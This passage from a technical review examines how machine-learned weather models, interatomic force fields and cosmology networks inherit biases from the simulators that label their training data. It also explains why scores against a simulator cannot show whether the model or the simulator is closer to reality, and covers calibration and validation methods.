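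The evidence for real weather is less direct. Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, on 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast length. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3% of them. HRES used newer versions of the simulator and a finer grid than ERA5, the source of GraphCast's labels, so GraphCast outperformed a better simulator than the one used to produce those labels. Smoothness does not seem to explain much of this advantage. When Lam and colleagues blurred both sets of forecasts by whatever amount gave the lowest error, GraphCast still had the lower error on 88.0% of the combinations. We would expect this result if GraphCast had learned from later observations, but the comparison doesn't isolate them as the cause.

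### ERA5, the operational analysis and HRES-fc0

Lam and colleagues scored GraphCast against ERA5 but scored HRES against HRES-fc0, a dataset they built from the starting (zero-hour) states of successive HRES forecasts. They did this because HRES starts from ECMWF's operational analysis, which the centre makes in real time for its daily forecasts. That analysis differs from ERA5, so HRES scored against ERA5 would have an error before its forecast began. With HRES-fc0, they scored a five-day HRES forecast against the starting state of the HRES forecast issued five days later.

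| | ERA5 | HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | one version from 2016 throughout | the version in use on the day |
| Grid | 31 km | about 9 km |
| Latest observations at 00:00 and 12:00 UTC | 9 hours after the stated time | 3 hours after |
| Latest observations at 06:00 and 18:00 UTC | 3 hours after | 3 hours after |
| Available | about 5 days later | in time for the forecast |

HRES-fc0 also differs slightly from the official operational analysis in ECMWF's archive, which includes an additional surface correction. According to *WeatherBench 2*, this difference mainly affects surface temperature and the first few steps of a forecast.

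ERA5 can use later observations because it has no forecast deadline and aims for a good analysis rather than a good forecast (Hersbach, 2023). Learned models that start from ERA5 at midnight therefore have an advantage, because their starting state already reflects nine hours of the weather they are supposed to predict. To avoid this, Lam and colleagues started GraphCast only at 06:00 and 18:00, when the look-ahead is three hours for both systems. *WeatherBench 2* starts its forecasts at 00:00 and 12:00 despite the mismatch, partly because some important comparison forecasts exist only for those times. The choice of start times changes GraphCast's error by up to 5%.

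ERA5 is not available in time to start today's forecast, so in daily use a model trained on it usually has to start from the operational analysis. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) calls the resulting mismatch a persistent challenge, though the average scores in *WeatherBench 2* suggest it is manageable. In forecasts for 2020, GraphCast and another learned model, Pangu-Weather, did about equally well from either starting point, and Pangu-Weather did so without retraining.

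The choice of reference can matter more. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the record* that switching between ERA5 and HRES-fc0 can reverse the ranking of two forecasting models. The two references differ noticeably in two-metre temperature, probably because at least one of them is biased. They can also agree and both be wrong, because they share much of their simulator code and many of their observations. For instance, on about 7% of mornings, both ERA5 and the operational analysis are several degrees too warm over the Ethiopian Highlands.

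## How learned models take over a simulator's errors

The training data for a weather model that learns from ERA5 include those false warm mornings in the Ethiopian Highlands, and nothing marks them as errors. Whether the model repeats them depends on how regularly they turn up in the same conditions. To see why, write a simulator label as a sum of three parts:

$$s(x) = y(x) + b(x) + e$$

Here $x$ is the case (such as an arrangement of atoms), $y(x)$ is the true answer, and $b(x)$ is the simulator bias for cases of that kind. The last term, $e$, is noise, which varies irregularly between similar cases and averages to zero. It counts as noise because a model cannot predict it from $x$, even if rerunning the simulator would give the same $e$.

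Suppose a model has to give one prediction $f$ for many cases so alike that $y$ and $b$ hardly differ between them. Its average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-s)^2\big] = \big(f-(y+b)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(e)$$

Training cannot change the second term. The first is zero when the model predicts the average label, $f = y + b$, so the prediction includes the bias but not the noise.

Suppose the true value is 10 and the simulator's labels have a bias of −2 and noise with a standard deviation of 3. The average of 9 labels typically differs from 8 by 1, and the average of 90,000 by 0.01. With more data, the model's prediction therefore approaches 8, which is off by 2. A typical single label is off by more, $\sqrt{2^2+3^2} \approx 3.6$.

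In practice, some researchers minimise absolute errors, which trains the model to predict the median label (also 8 here, if the noise is symmetric). A model too rigid to represent $b(x)$ will not learn all of it, and Koehler and Thuerey describe emulators that are more accurate than their own training data, partly for similar reasons. Averaging the finished model's predictions doesn't help, though, because the bias remains even when the random errors cancel, as Hogg and Villar point out about scientists combining many machine-made estimates.

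### Two functionals, one architecture

If a force field inherits bias from its labels, changing the density functional should change its errors. Kaplan, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide data to test this in *A Foundational Potential Energy Surface Dataset for Materials*. Their dataset, MatPES, has about 400,000 structures labelled with PBE and nearly as many labelled with r²SCAN, a numerically better-behaved relative of SCAN. They trained three network architectures on each set and measured each model's errors on held-out structures against the functional that produced its training labels. Typical energy errors were 31 to 45 meV per atom for the PBE models and 30 to 44 for the r²SCAN models.

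By that measure the two functionals are equally good sources of training labels, but their labels differ. *Aligning Heterogeneous DFT Datasets* (2026) matched 380,190 MatPES structures across the two sets and found an average difference in formation energy of 181 meV per atom for ionic compounds and 62 for covalent ones. Two models that each reproduce their labels to within about 40 meV must therefore usually give different energies for an ionic crystal, and at least one of them is wrong. The error is more likely to come from PBE, since Kaplan and colleagues note that it tends to underestimate the strength of weak ionic bonds.

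Their own tests do not settle this, because they use DFT as the reference. Shinagawa, Takamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Matlantis-PFP v8*, went to laboratory measurements. Their force field is a single network with a switch: the user chooses whether it should imitate PBE or r²SCAN. Average errors against experiment were:

| Property | PBE setting | r²SCAN setting |
|---|---|---|
| Formation energy, 1,100 crystals | 0.162 eV per atom | 0.080 eV per atom |
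| Surface energy, 8 metals | 0.45 J/m² | 0.27 J/m² |
| Melting point, 13 materials | 279 K | 133 K |

DFT calculations with r²SCAN also miss the measured formation energies by 0.080 eV per atom, so on this test the network is about as inaccurate as the calculations it learned from. The developers have a financial interest in this force field because they sell access to it. The comparison also doesn't fully separate the effects of the PBE and r²SCAN labels, because the network learned from both sets at once. But the PBE set was 20 times larger, so the advantage of r²SCAN can't come from having more labels.

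r²SCAN has biases too. Silicon melts at 1,687 K. The PBE setting gives 1,421 K and the r²SCAN setting 1,859 K, which replaces an error of 266 K with one of 172 K in the other direction.

Another force field shows a similar effect. *Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) reports that a model with separate outputs for the two functionals agrees better with measured thermal conductivities when it uses r²SCAN.

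### Hurricanes that are too weak

ERA5's winds are far too weak in tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons). *3DTCR* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared maximum wind speeds with IBTrACS, an international archive of storm records, for 2,242 forecasts in the western North Pacific in 2024. ERA5's speeds were too low by 15.4 m/s on average, and those from FuXi, a learned weather model trained on ERA5, were too low by 17.1 m/s. Both errors grow with storm strength, so $b(x)$ is worst for the storms that people most need to know about.

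Part of the gap comes from comparing a grid-box average with the strongest sustained wind at a point. But *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (Gomez, Poulain--Auzeau and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that reanalyses underestimate these winds by more than a coarse grid would explain. The records are also estimates, given in steps of 5 knots (about 2.6 m/s), but rounding cannot produce a 15 m/s gap.

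As with the functionals, different labels lead to different errors. Liu and colleagues simulated the storms again on a 3 km grid, which cut the average shortfall to 4.75 m/s. They then trained a second network to turn FuXi's coarse forecasts into storms like those in the fine simulations. Its shortfall was about 6.7 m/s, 60.7% smaller than FuXi's, which closed most of the gap between FuXi and the new labels. Liu and colleagues warn that the remaining shortfall in the fine simulations may carry over to models trained on them.

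A regular bias can be corrected where measurements exist. Gomez and colleagues trained small additional models to translate the output of two ERA5-trained weather models into the winds and pressures in the storm records, without changing the weather models themselves. This gave accurate intensity forecasts up to five days ahead, and even a linear correction drew useful information from the weather models' output. The weather models evidently forecast the storm's surroundings well enough for these corrections to work, even though their forecasts of the storm's own winds were poor.

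### Training on one simulated universe and testing on another

Cosmologists want to use galaxy maps to estimate how much matter the universe contains ($\Omega_m$) and how strongly that matter clumps ($\sigma_8$). They can observe only one universe, so they train networks on simulated ones. The CAMELS project has run thousands of simulations for this purpose, grouped into suites such as IllustrisTNG and SIMBA. The suites use different approximate formulas for how exploding stars and black holes push gas around.

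The labels here are exactly right, because the researchers chose $\Omega_m$ and $\sigma_8$ before each run, but the simulated galaxies may be wrong. This affects a network in much the same way as wrong labels would. The network learns the average $\Omega_m$ of the simulated universes that look like $x$, but in reality a universe that looks like $x$ may have a different value.

Testing a model on a second simulator gives some idea of how much it has taken on the errors of the first. *Learning cosmology and clustering with cosmic graphs* (2022) describes networks that infer $\Omega_m$ from galaxy catalogues. Given only the galaxies' positions, the networks were off by 12 to 13% on new catalogues from the simulation suite they had trained on, and by about 20% on another suite. Adding other galaxy properties, including rotation speed, gave the networks detail that was specific to the simulator.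 This cut the error on the training suite to between 3.5 and 4.7% but raised it above 20% on the other suite.

Networks trained on IllustrisTNG overestimated $\Omega_m$ in SIMBA, and networks trained on SIMBA underestimated it in IllustrisTNG. Inherited bias should produce these opposite errors. A network that inherits its own simulator's bias $b_A$ has an error of $b_A - b_B$ on a simulator with bias $b_B$, and swapping the simulators reverses the sign. A likely source of the bias is small galaxies, whose number depends heavily on the stand-in formulas. The average catalogue has 1,200 galaxies in SIMBA and 700 in IllustrisTNG.

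A network trained on one simulator sometimes works on another. In *Robust marginalization of baryonic effects for cosmological inference at the field level* (2021), a network trained on IllustrisTNG maps of total mass did about as well on SIMBA, with errors of 3.9% for $\Omega_m$ and 2.6% for $\sigma_8$. Total mass is mostly dark matter, which the stand-in formulas affect less than they affect galaxies. But *The CAMELS project* (2023) tried the approach on a third suite, ASTRID, and got biased values of $\sigma_8$, so the success on SIMBA did not show that the network had learned to ignore differences between simulators in general. In *Robust Field-level Likelihood-free Inference with Galaxies* (2023), a network trained on galaxy catalogues from ASTRID worked on the other suites, but networks trained on catalogues from IllustrisTNG or SIMBA did not.

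When a network fails on a new simulation suite, the cause need not be a bias in the simulator. In *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite*, Nagamine, Oku and colleagues (2026) took a network trained on 1,024 IllustrisTNG simulations and ran it unchanged on 201 simulations from a new suite. The typical error in $\Omega_m$, whose true values run from 0.1 to 0.5, rose from 0.035 to 0.132. But 46 of the new simulations had more galaxies than any training example, and without them the error was 0.053. Most of the failure in $\Omega_m$ therefore came from extrapolation, and only a modest part could have come from a difference in physics between the suites.

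The error in $\sigma_8$, which measures how clumpy matter is, rose from 0.093 to 0.124, and leaving out the 46 crowded simulations only brought it down to 0.107. In a series of simulations with the cosmology held fixed, a change in how the simulator forms stars raised the number of galaxies from 5,100 to 9,200, and the network's estimate of $\sigma_8$ rose from 0.74 to 0.89. The network had learned a link between galaxy numbers and clumpiness that did not hold when the extra galaxies had another cause.

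The network's error bars did not reveal its errors. The squared error divided by the square of the stated uncertainty should average about 1, but for $\sigma_8$ it averaged 22 even within the training range, so the error bars were nearly five times too small. At the new suite's standard settings, however, the error bars were about right, so the network would have passed a test run only at those settings.

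### Inherited and added error

A learned model's error on any case has two parts:

$$f - y = (s - y) + (f - s)$$

A learned model's error combines the error in the simulator's label with the model's departure from that label. Separating them requires comparing the model's prediction, the simulator's result and a measurement for the same cases. Subtracting the simulator's signed error from the model's then gives the model's departure from the label. This subtraction does not work for averages of absolute or squared errors.

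| Case | Simulator's error | Learned model's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclone winds (ERA5 and FuXi) | −15.4 m/s | −17.1 m/s | −1.7 m/s |
| Surface energy of metals (PBE) | −0.43 J/m² | −0.45 J/m² | −0.02 J/m² |
| Melting point of gold (PBE) | about −366 K | about −508 K | about −142 K |
| Melting point of platinum (PBE) | about 0 | about −475 K | about −475 K |

For the winds and surfaces, nearly all of the error was already in the labels. The two melting points come from Shinagawa and colleagues, whose force field melts both gold and platinum at temperatures hundreds of degrees too low. The two errors seem to have different causes. Earlier DFT work got platinum right with a functional of PBE's type, so platinum's error comes from the network's poor fit to its training data. For gold, PBE itself seems to be responsible for most of the error. This is less certain because direct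 DFT simulations of melting take too much computing, so the PBE figure for gold comes from another force field fitted to PBE. Comparing the force field only with experiment would have misled Shinagawa and colleagues by suggesting that both errors had the same cause.

A model can show a small difference in the last column without having copied the simulator's error. FuXi, for example, would have trouble with hurricane winds whatever its labels were, because its grid is coarse. The case for inheritance is much stronger where researchers changed the labels and the errors changed too, as happened with the functionals.

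Smoothing is the most common error that learned weather models add. Suppose a storm with 40 m/s winds will hit one of two islands, with equal chances, and the other will have 10 m/s winds. A forecast that picks one island is either exactly right or off by 30 m/s at both, so its expected squared error, summed over the two islands, is 900. A forecast of 25 m/s at both always has a summed squared error of 450. Training on squared error therefore favours forecasting a weakened storm at both islands, even though every label contains a full-strength storm at only one. Liu and colleagues call the cost of misplacing a storm the "double penalty". Smoothing is the same averaging described at the start of this section, but here it removes real weather as well as noise.

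Smoothing should get worse as the forecast gets longer and the storm's position becomes less certain, whereas an inherited bias is present from the first step. FuXi's typical wind error against the storm records is already 19.0 m/s after six hours and rises to 23.9 m/s after five days. The increase also includes ordinary forecast errors, so it is at best a rough estimate of the effect of smoothing.

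Models also add errors outside the range of their training data, as with the crowded universes. *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026) describes a benchmark of atmospheric emulators trained on ERA5. They do well at short forecasts, but when the experimenters warm all the oceans by the same amount, the emulators give very different and mostly unreliable responses. Models that had inherited an error from ERA5 would tend to share it, so much of this error must come from the models. But a shared error isn't necessarily inherited, because models trained on squared error can all smooth in the same way.

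### Emulators and confirmation bias

The three-way comparison requires running the simulator, and people often build an emulator because the simulator takes too much computing to run. Hogg and Villar argue that this leads to confirmation bias. They imagine two large cosmology experiments that both rely on emulators. Experiment A finds what everyone expected, and experiment B finds something startling about neutrino masses. Repeating either analysis with full simulations would be enormously expensive, and a funder would be far more willing to pay for B. An emulator error that produced A's result would therefore stay in the literature.

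As a hypothetical example, suppose that nature agrees with expectations in 90 of 100 analyses and departs from them in 10, and that emulator errors reverse the finding in a tenth of each group. The errors create 9 false surprises and hide 1 real one. Scientists then rerun only the 18 apparent surprises and weed out all 9 false ones. The one remaining error favours what people already believed, and one of the ten real surprises is lost.

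One objection is that full simulations also take a lot of computation, so scientists would mostly repeat the surprising ones anyway. Hogg and Villar give two answers. First, a successful emulator greatly reduces the computation needed for the original analysis, so the check requires far more by comparison. Second, an emulator does not compute exactly what the simulator does, as its vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input shows, so there is more to check. The first answer concerns only relative computation, since the emulator does not increase the amount a full simulation needs.

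 That matters for what a laboratory can afford to verify, even if the ratio looks worse.

Climate modellers are less worried about this. Gavin credits much of the success of emulators in that field to researchers' ability to check the results directly against the original physics-based model. A team could also run these checks without waiting for a surprising result, by picking a random sample of the emulator's calls before anyone knows the scientific result and rerunning only those with the physics-based model. If 300 random reruns turned up no serious error, the team could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of calls contain one.

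This would deal with most of the selection that worries Hogg and Villar, but not all of their concern. In reply to proposals for testing, they argue that no finite set of tests can cover every starting condition, and a random sample can easily miss a rare failure. It can also miss a bias that is too small to notice in a single call but may still shift a result that combines millions of calls. Rerunning the simulator finds only the errors that the emulator added, because the full simulation contains the inherited errors too.

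## Why a score against the simulator cannot show which of the two is right

Rerunning the simulator on a sample of cases compares the emulator with its simulator, and so do most of the test scores that researchers publish for simulator-trained models. Such a score averages the gap $f - s$ between prediction and label. Let $e = f - y$ be the model's true error and $b = s - y$ the simulator's whole error, this time including the noise. Then $f - s = e - b$, and the mean squared score is

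$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-s)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[e^2] + \mathbb{E}[b^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[eb]$$

People want to know the first term, but the test gives only the total. The last term depends on how far the model and the simulator make the same mistakes in the same cases, and it can change the score a lot. Suppose both have a typical (root-mean-square) error of 1 K. If their errors are unrelated, the model's root-mean-square score against the simulator is 1.41 K. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the score is 0.45 K, although the model is no more accurate. A model trained on the simulator's own labels will usually be closer to the second situation, because it inherits the simulator's bias.

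More test data would not show whether the model or the simulator is right. Adding the same amount to the errors $e$ and $b$ in any test case leaves $f - s$ unchanged, so any set of scores is compatible with a perfect simulator, a perfect model, or large errors in both.

### Three models and a cold simulator

Suppose a simulator is 2 K too cold everywhere, and three learned models forecast a day that will really reach 20 °C.

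| | Forecast | Score against the simulator | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 18 °C | – | 2 K |
| Model A, which copies the simulator | 18 °C | 0 K | 2 K |
| Model B, which is exactly right | 20 °C | 2 K | 0 K |
| Model C, which is 4 K too cold | 16 °C | 2 K | 4 K |

A benchmark that used this simulator as its reference would rank A first and B and C equal. B is warmer than the simulator and C is colder, but the sign of the difference doesn't tell us which is closer to the truth. If the simulator had been 2 K too warm, with the same three scores, C would have been exactly right and B would have been off by 4 K.

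Koehler and Thuerey conclude that a benchmark whose data come from the same source as the training data may unfairly penalise the better emulator. *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction* (Ramavajjala and Mitra, 2023) makes a similar point about weather models trained on ERA5. Scoring these models against ERA5 tests how well they have learned to approximate it. One model led the IFS on that test, but its lead vanished when the two were scored against weather station observations.

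Researchers often use such references knowingly. In *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested learned models on ten Oklahoma tornado events. They used ERA5 as the "ground truth" but stated that it is not the true state of the atmosphere. They wanted to compare models consistently, and ERA5 is a reasonable choice for that. For one event they also scored GFS, the American weather simulator, using GFS's own five-hour forecast as the reference, so any error GFS made in those five hours counted as correct.

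### Splitting the score with extra assumptions

Forecasting centres have long had this problem, because they score their forecasts against their own analyses. Peña and Toth (2014), in *Estimation of analysis and forecast error variances*, call the gap between a forecast and the analysis the "perceived error", to distinguish it from the true error. The perceived error depends on three unknowns: the size of the forecast error, the size of the analysis error, and the correlation between them. Scoring a longer forecast gives another equation but adds two more unknowns, a new forecast error and a new correlation.

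They get round this by assuming that true errors grow exponentially at a rate $\alpha$, starting from the analysis error $x_0$, and that each round of data assimilation reduces the correlation by the same factor $\rho$. The perceived error $d_i$ of a forecast made $i$ rounds earlier, a time $t_i$ before, is then

$$d_i^2 = x_0^2 + x_0^2 e^{\alpha t_i} - 2\rho^i x_0^2 e^{\alpha t_i/2}$$

This has only three unknowns however many forecast lengths there are, so a computer can fit them.

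Feng, Toth and Peña (2017), in *Spatially extended estimates of analysis and short-range forecast error variances*, tested an improved version using a simple simulator. They treated its output as the real atmosphere, so they knew its true state, and produced noisy observations from it. The method's estimates of the analysis error variance were within 6% of the actual values, while the data assimilation system's own estimates were off by 24 to 55%.

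That is a good result, but the same simulator produced both the "real" weather and the forecasts, so there was no simulator bias to find. Peña and Toth also propose an extra term for a simulator that drifts away from reality during the forecast, which adds three more unknowns. Even with this term, the method could not reveal an error that every forecast and analysis share from the start, because that error cancels in all the $d_i$. If a valley has no weather station and its forecasts and analyses are always 2 K too cold, the perceived errors will be the same as if both were unbiased.

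### What a bound on the simulator's error allows

A score becomes more informative with independent evidence that the simulator's root-mean-square error on the test cases is at most $d$. Root-mean-square differences behave like distances, so they obey the triangle inequality: the distance from the model to the truth cannot exceed the distance from the model to the simulator plus the distance from the simulator to the truth. If the model's root-mean-square score is $S$, then

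$$S - d \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[e^2]} \;\le\; S + d$$

For the cold simulator, $d$ is 2 K, so model A's true error is between 0 and 2 K, and B's and C's are between 0 and 4 K. Each model's true error is at one end of its range, so no narrower range would be guaranteed to contain it.

The same inequality implies that a ranking is correct when the two scores differ by more than $2d$. If one model scores $S_1$ and another scores $S_2 > S_1 + 2d$, the first model's true error is at most $S_1 + d$, and the second's is at least $S_2 - d$, which is larger. We could be sure that A was better than a rival only if the rival scored worse than 4 K against the cold simulator.

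This rule is too cautious when the two models make similar predictions. Let $D$ be the root-mean-square difference between their predictions, which anyone can compute without knowing the truth. The difference between their true mean squared errors is

$$S_2^2 - S_1^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_2-f_1)\,b\big]$$

and the last term cannot be larger than $2dD$ in either direction. The ranking is therefore already safe when $S_2^2 - S_1^2$ is more than $2dD$. For example, with scores of 3 K and 4 K, a bound of 1 K, and models that differ by 1 K, the comparison is 7 against 2, so the first model is really better even though the scores differ by less than $2d$.

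When the size of the simulator's error is known, and not just an upper limit on it, a good score can prove that the model is wrong. For example, the large-basis labels in ANI-1x are typically 33.2 meV/Å from the converged forces, so a model that scored 10 meV/Å on the structures that Kuryla and colleagues checked would have to be between 23.2 and 43.2 meV/Å from those forces. With the same score on SPICE, where the labels are off by 1.73 meV/Å, the range would be 8.3 to 11.7 meV/Å. These ranges are for the model's distance from converged DFT, and a bound on its distance from nature would need other evidence.

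### Where a bound comes from

Evidence about which of the two is right has to come mostly from measurements. A report by the US National Academies calls the available physical observations key to any assessment of a simulator, whether they come from nature, as with weather, or from a planned series of experiments. The report also allows for evidence from the literature and from expert judgement. The *Discussion* in the documentation for the software package mogp-emulator suggests asking experts how they would improve the simulator, because their answers give an idea of which of its outputs are likely to be wrong together.

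The usual statistical method for learning a simulator's error from measurements comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, who tried it on data from a nuclear radiation release at Tomsk. They write each measurement $z$ as

$$z = \eta(x,\theta) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon$$

where $\eta(x,\theta)$ is the simulator's output for case $x$ with its adjustable settings at $\theta$, and $\varepsilon$ is measurement error. The discrepancy $\delta(x)$ is what separates reality from the simulator even at the best settings, so it is the simulator's error $b$ with the sign reversed. They treat $\delta$ as an unknown smooth curve that averages zero before any data come in, and estimate it together with $\theta$. *Calibration and Sensitivity*, a textbook chapter, describes the approach as canonical.

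A toy example shows why the discrepancy is needed. O’Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, imagines a machine that converts effort $x$ into work. The simulator assumes that work is $\beta x$, and the true efficiency $\beta$ is 0.65. In reality friction takes a growing share, so the work is $0.65x/(1+0.05x)$. Fitting $\beta$ without a discrepancy term gives these estimates:

| Range of effort in the data | Estimate from 91 measurements | Estimate from unlimited data |
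|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.528 ± 0.007 | 0.529 |

More data shrinks the estimate's standard deviation but doesn't correct its error. In the last row, the estimate is about 17 of its standard deviations from the truth.

Adding $\delta$ makes the uncertainty on $\beta$ much wider and stops it from narrowing around a wrong value, but the estimate still misses the true value of 0.65. This is because for any $\beta$, some discrepancy makes the fit perfect. At an effort of 4, the machine does 2.17 units of work. An efficiency of 0.65 predicts 2.60 and needs a discrepancy of −0.43, while an efficiency of 0.50 predicts 2.00 and needs +0.17. The measurements determine only the sum of the prediction and the discrepancy, not how much each contributes. Statisticians therefore say that the discrepancy is not identifiable, and O'Hagan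 concludes that only prior knowledge can separate the two. Someone who knows about friction could add that the losses are zero at no effort and then increase, which should bring the estimate of $\beta$ closer to the truth.

Predicting the work itself is easier. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017) acknowledges that the method can give unreasonable settings, but finds it more robust at predicting measurements. In O’Hagan's example, predictions at an effort of 1.5, well inside the data, improve as measurements accumulate. At an effort of 6, with data only up to 4, more measurements don't help. Far outside the data, the estimated discrepancy returns to zero and the prediction relies on the simulator alone. At an effort of 20, a simulator with $\beta$ at 0.565 would predict 11.3 units of work, while the true value is 6.5.

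The same limit applies to $d$. Comparing a simulator with thermometer readings gives a bound on $d$ only for the kinds of place and weather in which people have taken readings. Applying that bound to a new kind of case assumes that the simulator is no worse there, which is usually what is in doubt.

The measurements also have to be accurate enough. *Model error moment estimation via data assimilation* (2016) shows that an estimate of a simulator's mean error is guaranteed to be within $\varepsilon$ if the analysis stays within $\varepsilon/(L+1)$ of the truth at every step, where $L$ limits how much the simulator can magnify a difference between two starting states in one step. With $L = 1$, guaranteeing the bias to within 0.1 K requires an analysis that is never off by more than 0.05 K. This is a worst-case guarantee, and random errors in the analysis would partly average out. But an analysis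 that shares the simulator's bias cannot meet the condition, and its errors would not average out.

### Checks that use only simulators

When measurements are missing, people rely on other evidence. Earth scientists argued about the value of such evidence in the early 1990s. Agencies were using groundwater models to assess a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and described such models as "verified" or "validated". *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argued that verifying a model of nature is impossible. A proof can be complete because everything in it is fixed by definition, but a groundwater model needs data on rock that nobody has fully sampled. Several different models can fit the same measurements. Two errors can also cancel, which makes a faulty model look correct.

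They preferred to speak of confirmation, which comes in degrees and grows with the number and variety of successful predictions. They also had some evidence that good fits mislead. In a review of five cases where hydrologists later checked a model's forecasts, none of the models had predicted accurately.

Taken strictly, the argument rules out verifying any scientific hypothesis, as Oreskes and colleagues accept, so it doesn't help much in deciding which simulators to trust. The dispute also continued, and Rykiel (1996) describes some ecologists who considered validation essential and others who considered it impossible. The 1994 paper makes a narrower claim that is more useful here, that agreement within a system or between systems does not show how well either represents nature.

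The most common check, testing on held-out simulator data, measures agreement with the simulator. It detects a model that has memorised its training cases or fits the labels badly. But the held-out labels come from the same program and contain the same bias, so model A, which reproduces that bias, gets a perfect score.

Refining the grid tests the simulator, but only for numerical error. With many numerical methods, halving the grid spacing cuts the discretisation error to about a quarter. The cold simulator might give 17.00 °C on a coarse grid, 17.75 °C on one twice as fine, and 17.94 °C on the next. These results are converging on 18 °C, so little numerical error remains. But if the 2 K error comes from a poor formula for clouds, the refined simulator is only solving the wrong equations more accurately. Refinement can even make a forecast worse. If a coarse grid had instead added 2 K of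 warmth, it would have cancelled the cold bias and given the correct 20 °C.

Koehler and Thuerey describe a related test, which scores an emulator against a different solver for the same equations. This test can detect errors specific to the solver that made the training data, but it doesn't test the equations either. Oreskes and colleagues make a similar point about comparing a program with an exact mathematical solution, which they consider a critical step in developing code. They would call this comparison "bench-marking" because it refers to an accepted standard whose absolute value nobody can know.

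Comparing simulators built on different formulas can also expose a bad formula, as with the cosmology networks that failed on a second simulation suite. If two simulators disagree, at least one must be wrong by at least half the difference. Coupled cluster and diffusion Monte Carlo differ by at least 8.3 kcal/mol on the buckyball complex, so at least one of them is off by more than 4 kcal/mol.

Agreement between two simulators does not set an upper limit on their errors, because the errors they share cancel in the comparison. Two simulators with typical errors of 2 K and a correlation of 0.95 between those errors would differ by only 0.63 K. Peña and Toth discuss earlier work that compared the analyses of two forecasting systems and had to assume a value for this correlation, because nobody knew the errors. Shared errors are likely when two systems have approximations, code or observations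 in common, as ERA5 and the operational analysis do. A third simulator helps only if its errors are different.

### Simulation-based calibration

Scientists also use simulators to estimate the settings that produced an observation, which is called simulation-based inference. The cosmology networks estimate the amount of matter in the universe this way. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, explain the method with a thrown ball. They draw 1,000 throwing angles from a prior, a distribution of plausible angles, and simulate how far each ball flies with some random wind. A network trained on these pairs then takes a distance and returns the posterior, a probability for every angle. For a throw of 13 m, it gives two likely ranges of angles, one low and one high.

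Simulation-based calibration checks whether such probabilities are right. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, give the procedure:

1. Draw an angle from the prior and simulate a throw.
2. Give the distance to the network and draw, say, 99 angles from its posterior.
3. Count how many of the 99 are smaller than the angle used in the simulation.
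4. Repeat many times and plot the counts.

If the posteriors are correct, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely and the plot is flat. If they are not, the shape of the plot can show what is wrong. A hump in the middle means the network's ranges are too wide, a U shape means they are too narrow, and a slope means its estimates are biased in one direction.

It can miss errors even in the calculation. A network that ignored the distance and always returned the prior would also produce a flat plot, because the angle in the simulation and the 99 draws would all come from the same distribution. *Coverage is not enough* (2026) warns more generally that the procedure can miss errors in the full structure of a posterior, particularly with many parameters.

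The test cannot detect this kind of simulator bias, because every throw in it is simulated. If air resistance makes real balls land a metre short and the simulator leaves it out, the plot will still be flat, but the angles estimated from real throws will be wrong. Talts and colleagues say that their check covers only the computation and gives no assurance that the model can capture the truth.

Talts and colleagues also recommend a posterior predictive check, which uses a real observation. The scientist takes settings from the posterior, runs the simulator with them, and sees whether the results resemble the observation. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as one of the few diagnostics sensitive to a wrong simulator. However, a badly trained network could also cause a failure, and passing is not enough to validate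 the result.

*Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) made another such check by training three types of network that did about equally well on simulated data, then applying them to real galaxies from the BOSS survey. The networks' answers differed noticeably, a sign that the real galaxies were unlike the simulated ones. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) likewise found that a network and a slower standard method agreed when the simulator was right but disagreed considerably when it was wrong.

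All of these checks can miss a constant offset. Suppose a satellite's reading equals the air temperature plus a little noise, but the simulator of the satellite wrongly subtracts 2 K. Every well-trained network then infers an air temperature of 22 °C from a real reading of 20 °C. Running the simulator at 22 °C gives a reading of 20 °C, so the posterior predictive check passes. This simulator would not count as misspecified under the usual definition, because some temperature reproduces the data perfectly. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) discusses a similar simple case, in which a simulator meets the standard definition of "well-specified" and still gives biased estimates.

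A few readings taken beside an accurate thermometer would reveal the offset, and the method in that paper uses a few such real pairs to correct the network. *MA-SBI* (2026) argues that these pairs are usually unavailable where people need the inference. It instead uses written side information, which a trained corrector converts into a shift of the observation. On the paper's own benchmarks, this worked as well as knowing the right correction. But where the simulator's structure was wrong and real pairs could reveal how, a method that used the pairs did better.

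## Cases where the learned model was more accurate than its training data

A learned model can be more accurate than the simulator that labelled its training data, but showing this requires a reference more accurate than that simulator. Koehler and Thuerey trained models on the output of coarse solvers, programs that compute how a fluid or similar system changes over time, and scored the models against finer solvers or exact solutions of the same equations. The labels included no observations, so these models, unlike weather models trained on ERA5, could not benefit from later measurements. Some were still more accurate than the solver they had learned from, which Koehler and Thuerey call emulator superiority.

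They measure it with the superiority ratio. The emulator and the coarse solver start from the same states and each run for $t$ steps, and then

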